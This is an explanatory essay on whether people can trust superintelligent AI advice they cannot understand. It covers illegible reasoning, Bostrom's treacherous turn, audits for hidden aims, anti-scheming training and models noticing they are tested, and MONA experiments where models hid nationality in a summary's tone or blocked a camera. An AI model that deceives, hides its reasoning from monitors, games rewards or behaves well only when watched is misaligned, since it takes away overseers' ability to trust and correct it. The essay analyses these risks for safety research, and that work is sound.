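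A model's chain of thought can also become hard to read. In January 2025 DeepSeek reported that R1-Zero, a model it had trained mainly for correct answers, switched between languages while reasoning. Later that year, Arun Jose examined 14 reasoning models and found that most wrote partly illegible chains of thought followed by readable answers. Anthropic's Claude models were the exception. When Jose made one model answer using only the legible parts of its reasoning, its accuracy fell by 53 per cent, so the illegible parts seem to have helped it reach correct answers. But when models tried the same question repeatedly, their less legible attempts were no more accurate. In September 2026 OpenAI said that the chain of thought of GPT-6 Astra, its leading model, had become harder to monitor.

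Whether an explanation needs to reflect how the system reached its decision depends on what a person wants from it. A valid argument that she can follow is enough to check the answer, as with the chess system's forced mate. But if she is trying to learn the system's goals, a neat argument that had nothing to do with its decision is worse than no argument, because she may stop looking.

### The price of an answer people can check

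Developers can also reward a system for writing answers that others can check. Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, did this for grade-school mathematics problems, with three roles for language models:

- A small verifier learns to predict whether a solution is correct.
- A "helpful" prover learns to write correct solutions that the verifier accepts.
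- A "sneaky" prover learns to write incorrect solutions that the verifier also accepts.

The two provers and the verifier train in repeated rounds. Each time the sneaky prover finds a new way to fool the verifier, the verifier learns from the deception, and the helpful prover has to adapt to a stricter verifier. The idea is that a solution clear enough for a small model should also be clear enough for a person in a hurry.

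The method worked for the helpful prover. As training went on, people with limited time became more accurate at checking its solutions, but less accurate at checking the sneaky prover's. The same training had also produced a better deceiver. In the experiment, the researchers knew which prover had written each solution. People who receive a clear solution from a superintelligence would not know whether it was written to help or deceive them, and they couldn't tell from its clarity.

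Models trained to give checkable answers, however, tend to solve fewer problems than models trained only to get the answer right. Researchers call this the legibility tax. DeepSeek saw a small version of this trade-off when it rewarded R1 for keeping its reasoning in one language. The reasoning became easier to read, but the model's performance dropped slightly.

Lower accuracy matters less when an unnoticed wrong answer is worse than no answer. Suppose one system answers 90 questions out of 100 correctly and people catch none of its 10 errors, while another answers 80 correctly and people catch 18 of its 20 errors. The second system gives people fewer correct answers, but only 2 of the 82 answers they rely on are wrong, compared with 10 out of 100 for the first. A pharmacist would probably prefer the second system, while someone looking for ideas for a novel might prefer the first.

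Developers may be able to avoid the loss by leaving the first model unchanged and training a second one to rewrite its solutions in a form people can check. People could use the rewritten solution to check the answer, but its argument might differ from the original, as OpenAI's Navier–Stokes paper differs from its Lean code.

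## Judging by results when the aim is hidden

People who can't follow a system's reasoning or rely on its explanations can still watch what happens when somebody takes its advice. Most people judge a dentist by whether the tooth still hurts, because they can't tell whether the dentist chose the best treatment. Judging a superintelligence by results is harder, because people may not know its aim, and it may detect that they are watching.

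### Predicting the winner but not the moves

A weak chess player watching Garry Kasparov, the former world champion, play an ordinary grandmaster can't predict either player's next move. Her best guess is the move that looks best to her, whoever is playing. Yet she can be fairly confident that Kasparov will win. Yudkowsky uses this example in *Belief in Intelligence*, an essay on the website Read the Sequences, and compares it to a friend driving you to the airport in an unfamiliar city. You don't know where the car will turn next, but you expect to catch your flight.

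Yudkowsky's point goes back to the science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge, who once tried to write about a human with artificially increased intelligence. His editor, John Campbell, rejected the story, telling him that nobody could write it. Arbital's *Vingean uncertainty* uses Deep Blue, the IBM program that beat Kasparov in 1997, to explain the difficulty. Anyone who could predict all of Deep Blue's moves could play as well as Deep Blue by making those moves. The difficulty doesn't arise in very simple games such as tic-tac-toe, where people already know the best moves. Deep Blue's programmers couldn't predict its moves, but they knew that it would try to win.

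Arbital adds an imaginary second program, RandomBlue. Before each move, a spectator writes down how likely she thinks Deep Blue is to make each legal move, and RandomBlue picks a move at random with those probabilities. Her forecast of the next move is the same for both programs, but she expects Deep Blue to win and RandomBlue to lose. If Deep Blue makes a move she thought unlikely, she suspects the move has a strength she missed, whereas she assumes such a move from RandomBlue is a blunder.

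The spectator's prediction depends on knowing Kasparov's aim as well as his skill. A commenter on the LessWrong copy of *Belief in Intelligence* points out that probabilities for each of his moves wouldn't be enough to predict the result without knowing that he is trying to win. If he had secretly decided to let his nephew win, his skill would make his defeat almost certain, and he could probably make it look accidental.

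The yogurt's subjects know a good deal about its skill but very little about its aim. They can expect the spaceship to fly, but they can't count on it carrying people. They could try to infer the aim from the results. Arbital suggests that if a short description covers the results of an agent's actions so far, it may also describe the agent's goal. Another LessWrong commenter gives the example of a thermostat. If a room stays at 20°C through cold nights and crowded parties, we can infer, without opening the thermostat, that something is probably controlling the temperature.

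But a thermostat with a timer that turns it off in June would keep the room at the same temperature all winter as one without a timer. Likewise, the yogurt's ten good years don't show that the eleventh will be good.

### Three hundred decisions without a failure

If a system's true failure rate is *p*, and its decisions succeed or fail independently, the chance that it makes 300 decisions without a failure is (1 − *p*)³⁰⁰. This chance is 5 per cent when *p* is about 1 per cent, and lower when *p* is higher. Statisticians therefore call about 1 per cent the upper 95 per cent confidence limit on the failure rate of a system with that record.

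A quick way to find the limit is to divide 3 by the number of cases, a method called the "rule of three". *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, 1995) recommended the rule to surgeons. Several published series of keyhole operations had reported no injuries to major blood vessels that led to a patient's death or the loss of a limb. By this rule, the true rate could still be as high as 4 in 1,000 for one series and 12 in 100 for another, because some series were small.

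The rule assumes that future cases will be like past ones, and that the past ones were independent. If the 300 decisions came in ten batches of 30, and all the decisions in a batch would succeed or fail together, we would have only ten independent results. The upper limit for a batch would then be 26 per cent instead of 1 per cent. An adviser who has worked only during an economic boom may have a record like this.

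The count also depends on what people notice. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* advises researchers who find no harm from a treatment to check how carefully, and for how long, the studies looked for it. A decision that will bankrupt a pension fund in 20 years counts as a success today. The count also depends on which decisions people include. Fairley (1981), in *Assessment for Catastrophic Risks*, showed that such choices affect the accident rates people calculate for nuclear power and the transport of liquefied natural gas. If a system has advised on 299 bus timetables and one war, hardly anyone would want to use all 300 decisions to estimate its chance of starting another war.

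The 1 per cent limit is also not an estimate of the failure rate. To estimate the rate, we have to combine the record with what we believed beforehand, which statisticians call a prior. Several standard priors are meant to assume as little as possible. One treats all failure rates as equally likely before the first case, and after 300 successes it gives a 1 in 302 chance that the next decision will fail. Another, the Jeffreys prior, puts more weight on rates near 0 and 100 per cent and gives a chance of 1 in 602. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* warns about this kind of conflict and recommends using whatever relevant information people have, even if this makes the result look less objective.

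### When a good record is no evidence

The relevant information about a superintelligence includes the possibility that it has bad aims. Let us give this a prior probability of 10 per cent and assume, for simplicity, that a system with good aims never fails. How much 300 successes should reassure us depends on what a system with bad aims would have done during those 300 decisions. By Bayes' rule, the probability of bad aims after the record is

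0.1 × *L* ÷ (0.9 + 0.1 × *L*),

where *L* is the chance that a system with bad aims would produce 300 successes.

| What a system with bad aims would do | Chance of 300 successes (*L*) | Probability of bad aims afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Fail 5% of the time | 1 in 4.8 million | 1 in 43 million |
| Fail 0.1% of the time | 74% | 7.6% |
| Behave well until it has power | 100% | 10% |

A record of 300 successes nearly rules out bad aims if a system with bad aims would fail 5 per cent of the time. If such a system would behave perfectly until it had power, the record is no evidence either way, and neither would three million successes be. We may also not know which kind of bad system to expect. If we think half of them would fail 5 per cent of the time and the other half would wait for power, 300 successes reduce the probability of bad aims from 10 to about 5.3 per cent. Further successes barely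 reduce it, because almost all the remaining probability of bad aims comes from systems that would wait.

Nick Bostrom calls this kind of change in behaviour a treacherous turn. In *Superintelligence* (2014), he argues that an unfriendly AI system would do well to act friendly at first and reveal its aims only once it was too strong for people to stop. It might also hide its strength by deliberately failing some of the harder tests. He imagines a system that lets its programmers shut it down because it expects them to build a successor with similar goals.

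Bostrom takes this possibility seriously because he thinks almost any level of intelligence can be combined with almost any final goal, and most goals are easier to achieve with more resources. A system could therefore seek power whether its goal was to cure diseases or to cover the planet in factories. If it also understood that people would switch it off for having the wrong goal, it would have a reason to behave well for the time being.

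However, a treacherous system that waits may be replaced by its developers before it acts, so its behaviour when it could have taken power is better evidence than hundreds of routine decisions. Suppose a treacherous system would have had a 20 per cent chance of acting at each of five such opportunities. If the system let all five pass, the probability that it has bad aims falls from 10 to 3.5 per cent. This inference works only if the system believed the opportunities were real, because a treacherous system that suspected a test would also have let them pass.

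### Reasons beyond our understanding

Philosophers of religion debated a similar problem before Bostrom wrote about AI. In 1979 William Rowe described a fawn that dies slowly and unseen in a forest fire. He argued that a perfectly good and all-powerful God would allow this only if it were necessary for some greater good. We can't see any such good, so Rowe concluded that there probably isn't one, and that the fawn's suffering is evidence that no such God exists.

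Sceptical theists reject the step from "we can't see a reason" to "there probably isn't one". According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Skeptical Theism*, they appeal to human cognitive limitations. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Skeptical Theism* explains that if we can't tell whether God has a reason for allowing an evil, we can't tell whether the evil is pointless, and so can't use it to argue against God's existence.

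In 1984 Stephen Wykstra proposed a general condition, CORNEA, for arguments like Rowe's. Under this condition, someone can say "it appears that there is no reason" only if she can reasonably believe that she would probably notice some difference if there were a reason. A farmer who looks over a gate and sees no cow can conclude that there is no cow in the field, but not that there are no ticks in the grass. Wykstra thought that God's reasons, like the ticks, would probably go unnoticed even if they existed.

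He supported this by comparing God to a parent. A one-month-old baby in pain can't expect to understand why its parents are allowing the pain, and Wykstra thought the gap between God's understanding and ours was at least as large. The example of the dog at the vet's works similarly. *Reconsidering the parent analogy* (2012) argues that the only published case for using the analogy this way has serious flaws. Rowe objected that loving parents who can't explain a child's pain usually stay with the child and comfort it, whereas many people who suffer feel no such presence. McBrayer's *Sceptical theism* (2015) also lists other defences, which argue from the limits of our grasp of morality and from conditions on what counts as evidence.

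CORNEA is nearly the same test as the calculation for the 300 decisions. Under CORNEA, we can say that a system appears to have good aims only if we could expect to notice a difference if its aims were bad. A good record cannot meet this condition if a treacherous system would behave well until it had power. But CORNEA may be too strict about weaker evidence. A bad system that failed 0.1 per cent of the time would probably have a clean record too, yet the record still reduced the probability of bad aims from 10 to 7.6 per cent. McBrayer objected that good inductive evidence often fails such conditions. In *Foundations of skeptical theism*, Wykstra and Perrine defend CORNEA against his main counterexample, partly by distinguishing the principle from a deeper one that they call CORE.

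Critics also say that sceptical theism would leave us unable to make moral judgements. If a walker found a child tied to a tree, badly hurt and close to death, almost everyone would say that she should untie the child and call an ambulance. But if God may have an unknown reason for allowing the child to suffer, the walker may be interfering with a greater good by helping. A natural reply is that unknown reasons are as likely to favour helping as not helping, so she should go by the reasons she knows. A consistent sceptical theist can't easily give this reply, because it assigns a probability to reasons that sceptical theists claim to know nothing about.

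The doubt also applies to what God tells people. Jonbäck discusses Bruce Russell's argument that, if sceptical theism is right, God might deceive us for the sake of a good we can't see. This matters even more with the yogurt. Someone who says its reasons are beyond us can't rely on its promise to respect people's rights in Ohio, since it might have had an unknown reason to lie.

### Danaher's dilemma for Bostrom

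In *Why AI Doomsayers are like Sceptical Theists and Why it Matters* (2015), the legal scholar John Danaher argues that Bostrom reasons like a sceptical theist. Bostrom's critics had proposed keeping an AI system in a sealed environment, testing it many times, and releasing it only if it behaved well. They would be inferring what the system is like from how it seems, as Rowe did with the fawn. Sceptical theists reject this kind of inference because an apparent evil may serve some good that a much greater mind can see and we cannot. Bostrom appeals to the same gap in ability to argue that an AI's apparent kindness may serve some evil.

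Danaher thinks Bostrom's move leads to one of two uncomfortable conclusions. The first is that the idea of a treacherous turn is absurd. If AI systems can hide their abilities, perhaps a self-driving car or Watson, the IBM program that won the quiz show *Jeopardy!* in 2011, was already waiting for a chance to turn on us. Danaher also compares Bostrom to the philosopher David Hume, who argued that past sunrises can't prove the sun will rise tomorrow. We sensibly ignore Hume's doubt in daily life, so perhaps we should ignore Bostrom's too.

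The other conclusion is that Bostrom is right and should be far more worried than he is. If we can't tell a safe system from one waiting for a chance to harm us, we should stop all AI research and hope that nobody has already built a dangerous one. Pointing to the benefits of AI wouldn't help, because they may be part of a plan that harms us later. Danaher doesn't choose between the two conclusions. He wants people in the debate to decide how likely a scenario has to be before they take it seriously.

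The comparison with Hume is the weaker part of his case. Hume's doubt applies to every regularity and gives no particular reason to expect a change tomorrow. Bostrom gives a reason to expect one, since a system with bad aims would gain by behaving well until it had power. Banks deal with a similar possibility when a customer repays three small loans early and then asks for a very large one, and they can investigate him without doubting every other regularity.

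Danaher has also withdrawn part of the example about Watson. In a summary for the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies (IEET), he reports an objection from the researcher Kaj Sotala, who said we can be confident that no existing system has thought of deceiving us because we know a lot about how such systems work. Danaher concedes he went too far, but he still doubts that we would recognize when a system first had that thought. Sotala's objection was also easier to make about the systems of 2015 than about today's.

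Danaher's case for stopping all research also doesn't follow from the treacherous turn alone. If a treacherous system could match a record of good behaviour, that record doesn't change the probability of bad aims. Someone who started at 10 per cent stays there, as does someone who had good reason to start at one in a million. Good behaviour can't settle their disagreement, so they have to argue about the evidence behind their starting points.

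### Excusing everything and condemning everything

If people can't know a superintelligence's reasons, its defenders can excuse anything it does and its accusers can condemn anything it does. When the yogurt threatens to shoot people who depart from its plan, defenders can say the threat may prevent a disaster that only the yogurt can foresee. Accusers can suspect that the yogurt lets people run their own administration again because it wants them to stop watching.

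The laws of probability limit what either side can say. An accuser who puts the chance of treachery at 10 per cent may decide that kind acts make her more suspicious, since a deceiver would be kind, but then unkind acts have to make her less suspicious. Her present estimate must equal the average of the estimates she would hold after each thing the yogurt might do next, weighted by how likely she thinks each is. For example, if she thinks the next act has an 80 per cent chance of being kind, and a kind act would raise her estimate to 12 per cent, an unkind one would have to lower it to 2 per cent. If she would treat both as signs of treachery, she should raise her estimate now and explain what evidence supports the higher figure.

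A more specific suspicion is that the yogurt counted on human vanity to spoil its first formula. It rests on what such a clever yogurt could foresee, but the yogurt could have foreseen the failure without intending it. A doctor who prescribes a week of antibiotics may know that a third of her patients will stop taking them after three days, and still not want any of them to relapse.

However, a doctor who foresees this usually explains why the last four days matter or asks the patient to come back. A yogurt that wanted the formula to work could have pointed out the step that nobody should change, or offered to check the economists' changes before they took effect. The story mentions no such help in the five years before the collapse, during which the yogurt's factory grew to stretch two miles along the river.

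If a yogurt that was setting a trap would have a 90 per cent chance of staying silent, and a well-meaning one a 30 per cent chance, the silence is three times as likely from the yogurt setting a trap. Someone who had put the chance of a trap at 10 per cent would then raise it to 25 per cent. These figures are guesses, and the 30 per cent is harder to defend. A well-meaning yogurt might have considered one clear warning enough, or thought that people would never accept its help until they had seen the result of refusing it.

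A defender could argue that we can't infer anything from the yogurt's silence because we have no idea what a well-meaning superintelligence would do. That would bring the suspicion back to 10 per cent, but for the same reason she couldn't count the ten good years in the yogurt's favour.

### Looking for a hidden aim

A defender of Bostrom could reply to Danaher that the treacherous turn undermines only evidence that a patient deceiver could easily fake, such as a long run of helpful decisions. People can also examine how a system came about, what happens inside it, and what it does in varied tests, whereas theologians have no comparable way to investigate God.

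The 10 per cent prior should depend on how developers trained the system. If they rewarded it for winning people's approval, it could have learned that deception earns rewards. A lower prior would be more reasonable if deception could have earned it few rewards, though training can produce aims that nobody intended.

Examining a system's internal workings could reveal a plan that it has never acted on. Bostrom expects a sufficiently clever system to realize that people might be doing this and to disguise its thinking. But disguising it would take considerable ability, which the system might not have at first. He describes a short period after a system first thinks of deceiving people and before it hides the thought. Developers who save copies of a system throughout its training could search them for that period, if they knew what to look for.

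To test whether people can find a hidden aim, Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic trained a language model in March 2025 to pursue high scores from reward models, the programs that predict how people will rate an answer. They first trained it on documents describing 52 invented biases of reward models, such as giving recipes higher scores if they include chocolate. Then they trained it to exploit 47 of these biases and to conceal its aim when asked about it. The model also began to exploit the other five, which had appeared only in the documents. This suggests that it had acquired a general aim rather than 47 separate habits.

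Four teams of researchers who didn't know the aim then investigated the model. Three teams had access to the model's weights and training data, and all three found the aim. Their methods included searching the data and looking for recognizable concepts in the model's internal activity. The fourth team could only converse with the model and did not find the aim.

If such an investigation caught three out of four hidden aims and never raised a false alarm, a clean result would reduce a 10 per cent suspicion to 2.7 per cent. Three hundred good decisions wouldn't reduce it at all, because a patient deceiver would make them too. But four attempts are far too few to establish the success rate, which could plausibly lie anywhere between 19 and 99 per cent. The task was also easier than the one Bostrom has in mind, because Marks and colleagues had planted the aim with documents that described it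 openly, and the model was not a superintelligence.

Impressive results on behavioural tests can be hard to interpret. In September 2025 Bronson Schoen and colleagues, from Apollo Research and OpenAI, tried to train two of OpenAI's models, o3 and o4-mini, not to take covert actions, such as lying about their work or deliberately doing badly on a test. They taught the models to reason about a set of principles against such behaviour before acting. Across 26 tests unlike those in training, the rate of covert actions fell from 13 to 0.4 per cent for o3 and from 8.7 to 0.3 per cent for o4-mini.

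However, the models sometimes wrote in their chain of thought that they were probably being tested, and did so more often after the training. Schoen and colleagues found evidence that this awareness itself reduced covert actions, and that models which were unaware of the test took more of them. Some of the improvement may therefore reflect better behaviour under observation. (As with the planted hints, a model could also notice a test without mentioning it.)

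Tests can still be informative if a system recognizes most of them. Suppose a system with bad aims recognizes 80 per cent of tests and behaves well in those. In the rest, it takes a covert action one time in ten, so it gives itself away in 2 per cent of all tests. It would have about a 1 in 430 chance of getting through 300 independent tests. If testers initially put the probability of bad aims at 10 per cent, a clean result would reduce it to about 1 in 3,900. But if all 300 tests shared a feature that the system had learned to recognize, a clean result would provide no evidence about its aims. Testers therefore gain more from varying their tests than from adding more of the same kind.

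The people in Scalzi's story could have run such tests with very little yogurt, because a spoonful is enough to start a new batch. They could have used some of the first jar to grow a hundred small cultures and given each a different account of the outside world. A culture that believed yogurt already ruled the planet would have had much less reason to pretend. The testers would have had to convince it, though, and that would probably have been hard, because the original was intelligent enough to solve fusion by the end of its first week.

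## Whether to act on advice no one understands

A government that receives a plan it can't understand still has to do something about its debt. It can refuse the plan, follow it exactly, adjust it, or hand over control to the plan's author. The government in Scalzi's story adjusted the first plan, then handed over control after the economy collapsed. Adjusting a plan can be worse than either refusing it or following it exactly, even though it seems moderate because it keeps most of the advice and leaves people in charge.

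### How a change can ruin a good plan

Suppose a superintelligence advises a city council to close streets to cars and add buses. Let *x* be the amount of street the council closes and *y* the number of buses it adds, each on a scale from 0 to 10, and suppose the value to the city is

*x* − (*x* − *y*)².

Closing streets makes the city more pleasant, so *x* counts in the plan's favour. The squared term is the penalty for a mismatch, because people are stranded if there are too few buses and some buses run empty if there are too many.

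| Choice | *x* | *y* | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Follow the full plan | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Close every street but cut the buses to 4 | 10 | 4 | −26 |
| Keep the buses at 4 and close fewer streets | 4.5 | 4 | 4.25 |

If a council cuts the buses to 4 because they are too expensive, it keeps most of the plan but ends up far worse off than if it had done nothing. If it can't afford more than 4, it should also close fewer streets.

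In 1956 the economists Richard Lipsey and Kelvin Lancaster proved a general result they called the theory of the second best. Economists had worked out conditions for an efficient economy, for example that the price of a good should equal the cost of producing one more unit. Lipsey and Lancaster showed that if something prevents an economy from meeting one of these conditions, meeting the others is generally no longer desirable. In *On Lipsey and Lancaster and Wiens on the theory of second best*, Schwarz poses the wider question of whether people who can't reach an ideal should get as close to it as they can. *The General Theory of Second Best Is More General Than You Think* extends the theorem well beyond economics.

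The theorem doesn't identify which real plans are fragile. *Welfare Economics and Second-Best Theory* goes further and says the theory is fine for blackboard demonstrations but can't help anyone analyse real policies, which seems too harsh. Even in the city, cutting the buses from 10 to 9 would lower the value only from 10 to 9. If the value were simply *x* + *y*, cutting the buses to 4 would still leave 14 of the original 20. Adjusting a plan is dangerous when its parts depend on each other and the person making the change doesn't know how. The economists in the story were in that position, although the yogurt had warned them that the formula was fragile.

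Experts may be even more tempted to adjust the advice they receive. Danaher's *The Threat of Algocracy* discusses chess teams that each combined a person with a computer. The best teams weren't the ones with the best human players, because top players were too inclined to second-guess the computer.

The government could have adjusted the plan more safely by telling the yogurt which parts it couldn't accept and asking for a new formula. If the city's adviser had known that the council would never pay for more than 4 buses, the adviser could have recommended closing 4.5 streets' worth of road. That would have required the council to state its limit before it started and the adviser to want to help.

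### What exact obedience depends on

The full plan comes out best in the table only because the formula for its value is correct. Suppose that each bus carries two and a half times as many people as the adviser thought. The value is then *x* − (*x* − 2.5*y*)², so the council's uninformed decision to cut the buses to 4 gives 10, while the full plan gives −215. The adviser could also be right about the buses but have an aim the council doesn't share. If it wanted empty streets for its own purposes, it might recommend closing all of them whatever happened to the passengers.

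Following a plan exactly is the best choice only if the plan is sound and its author is aligned. Someone who can't verify these conditions has to estimate how likely they are to hold and how much harm the plan could do if they don't. Suppose a good plan is worth 10 and refusing is worth 0. If a bad plan is worth −90, following the plan is better on average only if the chance that it is good is above 90 per cent. If a bad plan is worth −990, the chance has to be above 99 per cent. An error in a formula for a national economy could perhaps do that much damage, unlike an error in a bus timetable.

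Refusing can also do harm. If doing nothing would mean a loss of 50, the council should take the first of these gambles whenever the chance of a good plan is above 40 per cent. The yogurt's two offers differed in roughly this way, because doing nothing had become worse by the second. The government had a large debt when it received the first offer and a ruined economy when it accepted the second. It could find the second offer attractive without trusting the yogurt any more than before, which would suit an adviser that wanted power.

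The council can start the plan and stop if things go badly, provided the plan closes streets and adds buses together. Stopping after 3 closures and 3 buses still leaves a value of 3. If the plan closes every street before the first bus arrives, stopping then leaves the city at −90. People who can't follow a plan can still ask for a version in stages, each worth having even if the next one never happens. They would still have to trust the adviser about what each stage was worth until they had tried it.

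Handing control to the adviser removes the danger that people will adjust its plan clumsily, because the adviser knows how the parts fit together and can change all of them as events require. But people then lose the chance to refuse the next step, which they would have with a written plan. A written plan also shows them in advance what they will have to do, even if they can't see why. An adviser with full control can do things nobody has thought of, so its aim matters even more.

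### What the ants could ask for

People who hand over control might attach conditions to limit what the system does. The computer scientist Vincent Conitzer examines some possible conditions in *What Would It Look Like to Align Humans with Ants?*, which is written as the imagined memoirs of humans who serve ants. He uses ants because nobody can give an example of an option that humans could never conceive of. He assumes the humans obey their instructions and asks which instructions would turn out well by the ants' own standards.

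In the first memoir, the humans perform only tasks that ants recognize, such as building bridges and spearing anteaters. They are unlikely to do anything bizarre, but they also never study disease. When many ants start dying, the humans keep building bridges for the survivors. In a later memoir, the humans are allowed to study whatever they like in their spare time, and they identify the fungus that is killing the ants. But they still perform only the familiar tasks, so the colonies collapse.

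The ants have a reason to want such narrow limits. In another memoir, the humans may act as they please, but they get the most satisfaction from killing anteaters near ant colonies. They cover much of the land with anteater farms, release the animals next to the colonies and spear them, usually before they harm the ants. The ants would be better off without humans, but they can't understand what an anteater farm is.

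The ants could instead limit the humans to giving information. This prevents the farms, and the humans become quite good at telling the ants where food and predators are. But many ants can't escape an anteater even when they know where it is, and nobody can explain a fungus to an ant. The yogurt's first formula had a similar weakness, because it could help only a government able to carry it out.

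A looser rule lets the humans act on theories the ants don't understand, as long as the ants would recognize each action. The humans can lead an infected ant away from the colony, but they can't develop an antifungal drug, and many colonies die. The rule also still allows some tricks. Conitzer points out that humans who enjoyed rescuing ants could use the same familiar nudges to lead them towards an anteater before rescuing them.

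Another possibility is a rule that protects a few fixed things, such as the ant hill, and leaves the humans free to do everything else. The humans can then prevent diseases and deflect meteorites without redesigning the ants' lives. They also fill Mars with laboratories and spread through the galaxy to keep the ants safe, though the ants don't know what a planet is. The ants stay on Earth, because living anywhere else would require changes to the hill. They might have accepted a slightly different hill in exchange for a new planet, but under this rule no one can offer them that choice.

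In the last memoir, the humans try to work out what the ants would want if they understood everything that humans understand. This could prevent both the farms and the excessive respect for ant hills. A Council for the Determination of Counterfactual Ant Preferences decides that some ants would like to travel at close to the speed of light to watch other colonies develop at high speed, though its members disagree and the ants can't settle the matter. An ant that understood relativity would be so different from a real one that its preferences might be a poor guide to what real ants want. If the Council gave up and tried to maximize the ants' pleasure, it would be acting on its own idea of what is good for ants.

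Conitzer thinks people might be more comfortable leaving such decisions to a superintelligence if moral realism is true, that is, if there are facts about right and wrong. A superintelligence would be more likely than people to discover these facts. But he asks whether we would accept the result if the right thing turned out to be letting humanity die out gradually and filling the universe with a society of lizards.

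### Smaller gaps and smaller hopes

None of these policies gives the ants everything they could want, and Conitzer wonders why talented researchers still work on similar policies for AI. His main suggestion is that many of these researchers are imagining a smaller gap than the one between humans and ants.

Some people may expect AI to exceed humans in every subject, but only to the level that a gifted person could just about reach in one subject after a lifetime of study. People could then still contribute usefully to decisions. Conitzer doubts that humans are already near the limit of possible intelligence, because they appeared so recently. He takes more seriously the idea that language and culture let human understanding keep growing, but says nobody can be confident that it will reach everything important. He cites quantum physics, which is still hard to understand intuitively, though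 physicists can follow its calculations.

Researchers may also be worried about systems that aren't superintelligent. A system could design and release a deadly organism faster than anyone could respond, even if it understood most things less well than people do. It could imitate people well enough to become powerful while understanding very little. It might not be much cleverer than its makers but be able to build something that was much cleverer. Or it could surpass people intellectually but have no access to what human experience is like, so people would have something to teach it. Conitzer regards these as real dangers and thinks policies that fail the ants could work against some of them.

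The comparison with ants may also be misleading about how much people would lose under such rules. Unlike ants, people can test a drug without understanding its chemistry, so they would lose less if a system were restricted to actions they recognize.

Another reply is to accept the losses. Conitzer grants that some of the outcomes in the memoirs may not be so bad and that "maybe we can settle for that", provided people acknowledge what they are giving up. The ants that received only bridges died of a fungus that would have killed them anyway, but the ants beside the farms were worse off than if humans had never served them. Someone who fears harm from a superintelligence's help more than a disaster it fails to prevent should prefer the narrow rule, though the case for it is weaker if a disaster is coming that people can't prevent by themselves.

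### Approving only steps that people can judge

Researchers at Google DeepMind have tested a training method with a similar idea behind it. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a system learns to choose actions that bring the highest total reward over a whole task. It may therefore learn to take an early step that looks harmless but lets it cheat later. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, reward each step separately instead. MONA stands for myopic optimization with non-myopic approval. The reward for a step is

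*r*ᴵ + *r*ᴬ,

where *r*ᴵ is what the step earns immediately and *r*ᴬ is an overseer's estimate of how much it will help later. The overseer must make this estimate without seeing what happens next. If a step will pay off later in a way the overseer can't foresee, the system gets no reward for that, so training gives it no reason to learn the step.

Farquhar and colleagues compared the two kinds of training in three settings where cheating took more than one step:

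- A language model wrote tests for a computer program and then wrote the program. Under ordinary training, it learned to write correct but trivial tests, some of which all had the same answer, and its programs did badly on a separate set of good tests. Under MONA, it earned less reward but wrote better programs.
- A language model summarized a loan application without the applicant's nationality, then made a decision from the summary alone. The researchers had constructed the data so that nationality always predicted the right decision. Under ordinary training, the model learned to convey nationality through its tone. It described a Welsh teacher's finances favourably and an English teacher's identical finances with suspicion, and a monitor that looked for mentions of nationality noticed almost nothing. Under MONA, changing the nationality didn't affect the decisions.
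- A program playing a simple grid game was supposed to push one box into a hole, at which point a camera would end the game. Under ordinary training, it learned to block the camera and push in two boxes. Under MONA, it pushed in one.

MONA prevented the cheating even though the overseer couldn't detect it. But when the researchers based approval on results, the cheating came back. In the loan task, they had a fixed copy of the model decide on the loan, and approved a summary if it led to the right decision. The model writing the summaries went back to hiding nationality in its tone, because the copy responded to tone too. An overseer using MONA therefore has to judge whether a step seems sensible, and must not reward it merely because it worked.

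MONA doesn't prevent cheating within a single step. A model could write a program that recognizes each test and prints the expected answer. It still has a reason to make a step look better to the overseer than it is, as the models that Wen and colleagues trained for approval did. It will also tend to miss good ideas that the overseer can't appreciate. In the second game between the program AlphaGo and the Go champion Lee Sedol, top players thought AlphaGo's 37th move was a blunder and only later saw that it was brilliant. Farquhar and colleagues think a system trained with MONA would find it difficult or impossible to learn such a move. In January 2025, they considered MONA unnecessary for the systems of the time and proposed it for much more capable ones.

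A system trained this way would probably not have produced the yogurt's formula, because the economists would have disapproved of any step whose purpose they couldn't see. Similarly, an overseer might reject closing streets before the buses arrive, even if the buses were certain to come. The city would lose some of the benefit, but the council would be less likely to spoil the plan by misunderstanding it.

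The overseer in the grid game had unusually good judgement, because the researchers calculated its approval from a program that already played as they wanted. Heath (2026), in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, replaced this with approval that a simple model learned from examples. In the original researchers' published data for a neural network playing the game, ordinary training led to cheating in 91.5 per cent of games, while MONA led to no cheating and the intended behaviour in 99.9 per cent. With learned approval, Heath's best run also showed no cheating, but the program behaved as intended in only 11.9 per cent of games.

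This result doesn't show that the program is safe, because a program that fails at nearly everything has little opportunity to cheat. Heath acknowledges this, and he acknowledges that his runs were very short, with at most 3,072 training steps compared with about a million in the original work. He ran most settings only once. Longer training might produce a competent program or bring the cheating back.

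### Being ruled for reasons nobody can examine

Some philosophers think that people would have a legitimate complaint even if the yogurt's plans were sound, it meant well and everyone prospered. Danaher uses the word "algocracy" for government that relies on computer algorithms to organize decisions and limit what people can do. He argues that public decisions are legitimate only if people can participate in them and understand them, and that growing reliance on algorithms leaves less room for both. He thinks results matter as well as procedure, and he credits algorithms with good results and possibly with reducing human bias, but he argues that these benefits don't fully make up for the loss of participation and understanding.

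He also thinks that people need more than a rough account of a system's purpose. If an algorithm selects people for tax audits, telling them only that it finds likely tax evaders isn't enough. They must be able to examine and challenge the factors it uses, though they don't need to know every detail. A right to have a person review the decision may not help much, because a reviewer who can't understand the system can't properly check its decision. If only a few specialists understand it, everyone else has to rely on them.

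The philosopher Seth Lazar (2022), in *Legitimacy, Authority, and Democratic Duties of Explanation*, asks for explanations that are easier to provide. He distinguishes what the powerful decide from how they decide it and whether they have the right to. He argues that people have a reason to overthrow even a wise and kind dictator, simply because he is a dictator. In Lazar's view, those who govern must enable a reasonably competent citizen to tell whether they are using their power properly and with the people's authorization. They therefore owe explanations to the whole political community, as well as to the person affected by a decision.

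These explanations need to tell citizens which rules a system applies, what evidence it uses, whether it treats similar cases alike and who is responsible for it. They don't have to cover its technical workings. Lazar's example is Robodebt, an Australian automated system that sent thousands of people demands to repay welfare benefits. During a class action, it emerged that the system estimated debts by averaging people's income, a rule it should not have applied. People didn't need to understand machine learning to see that this was wrong.

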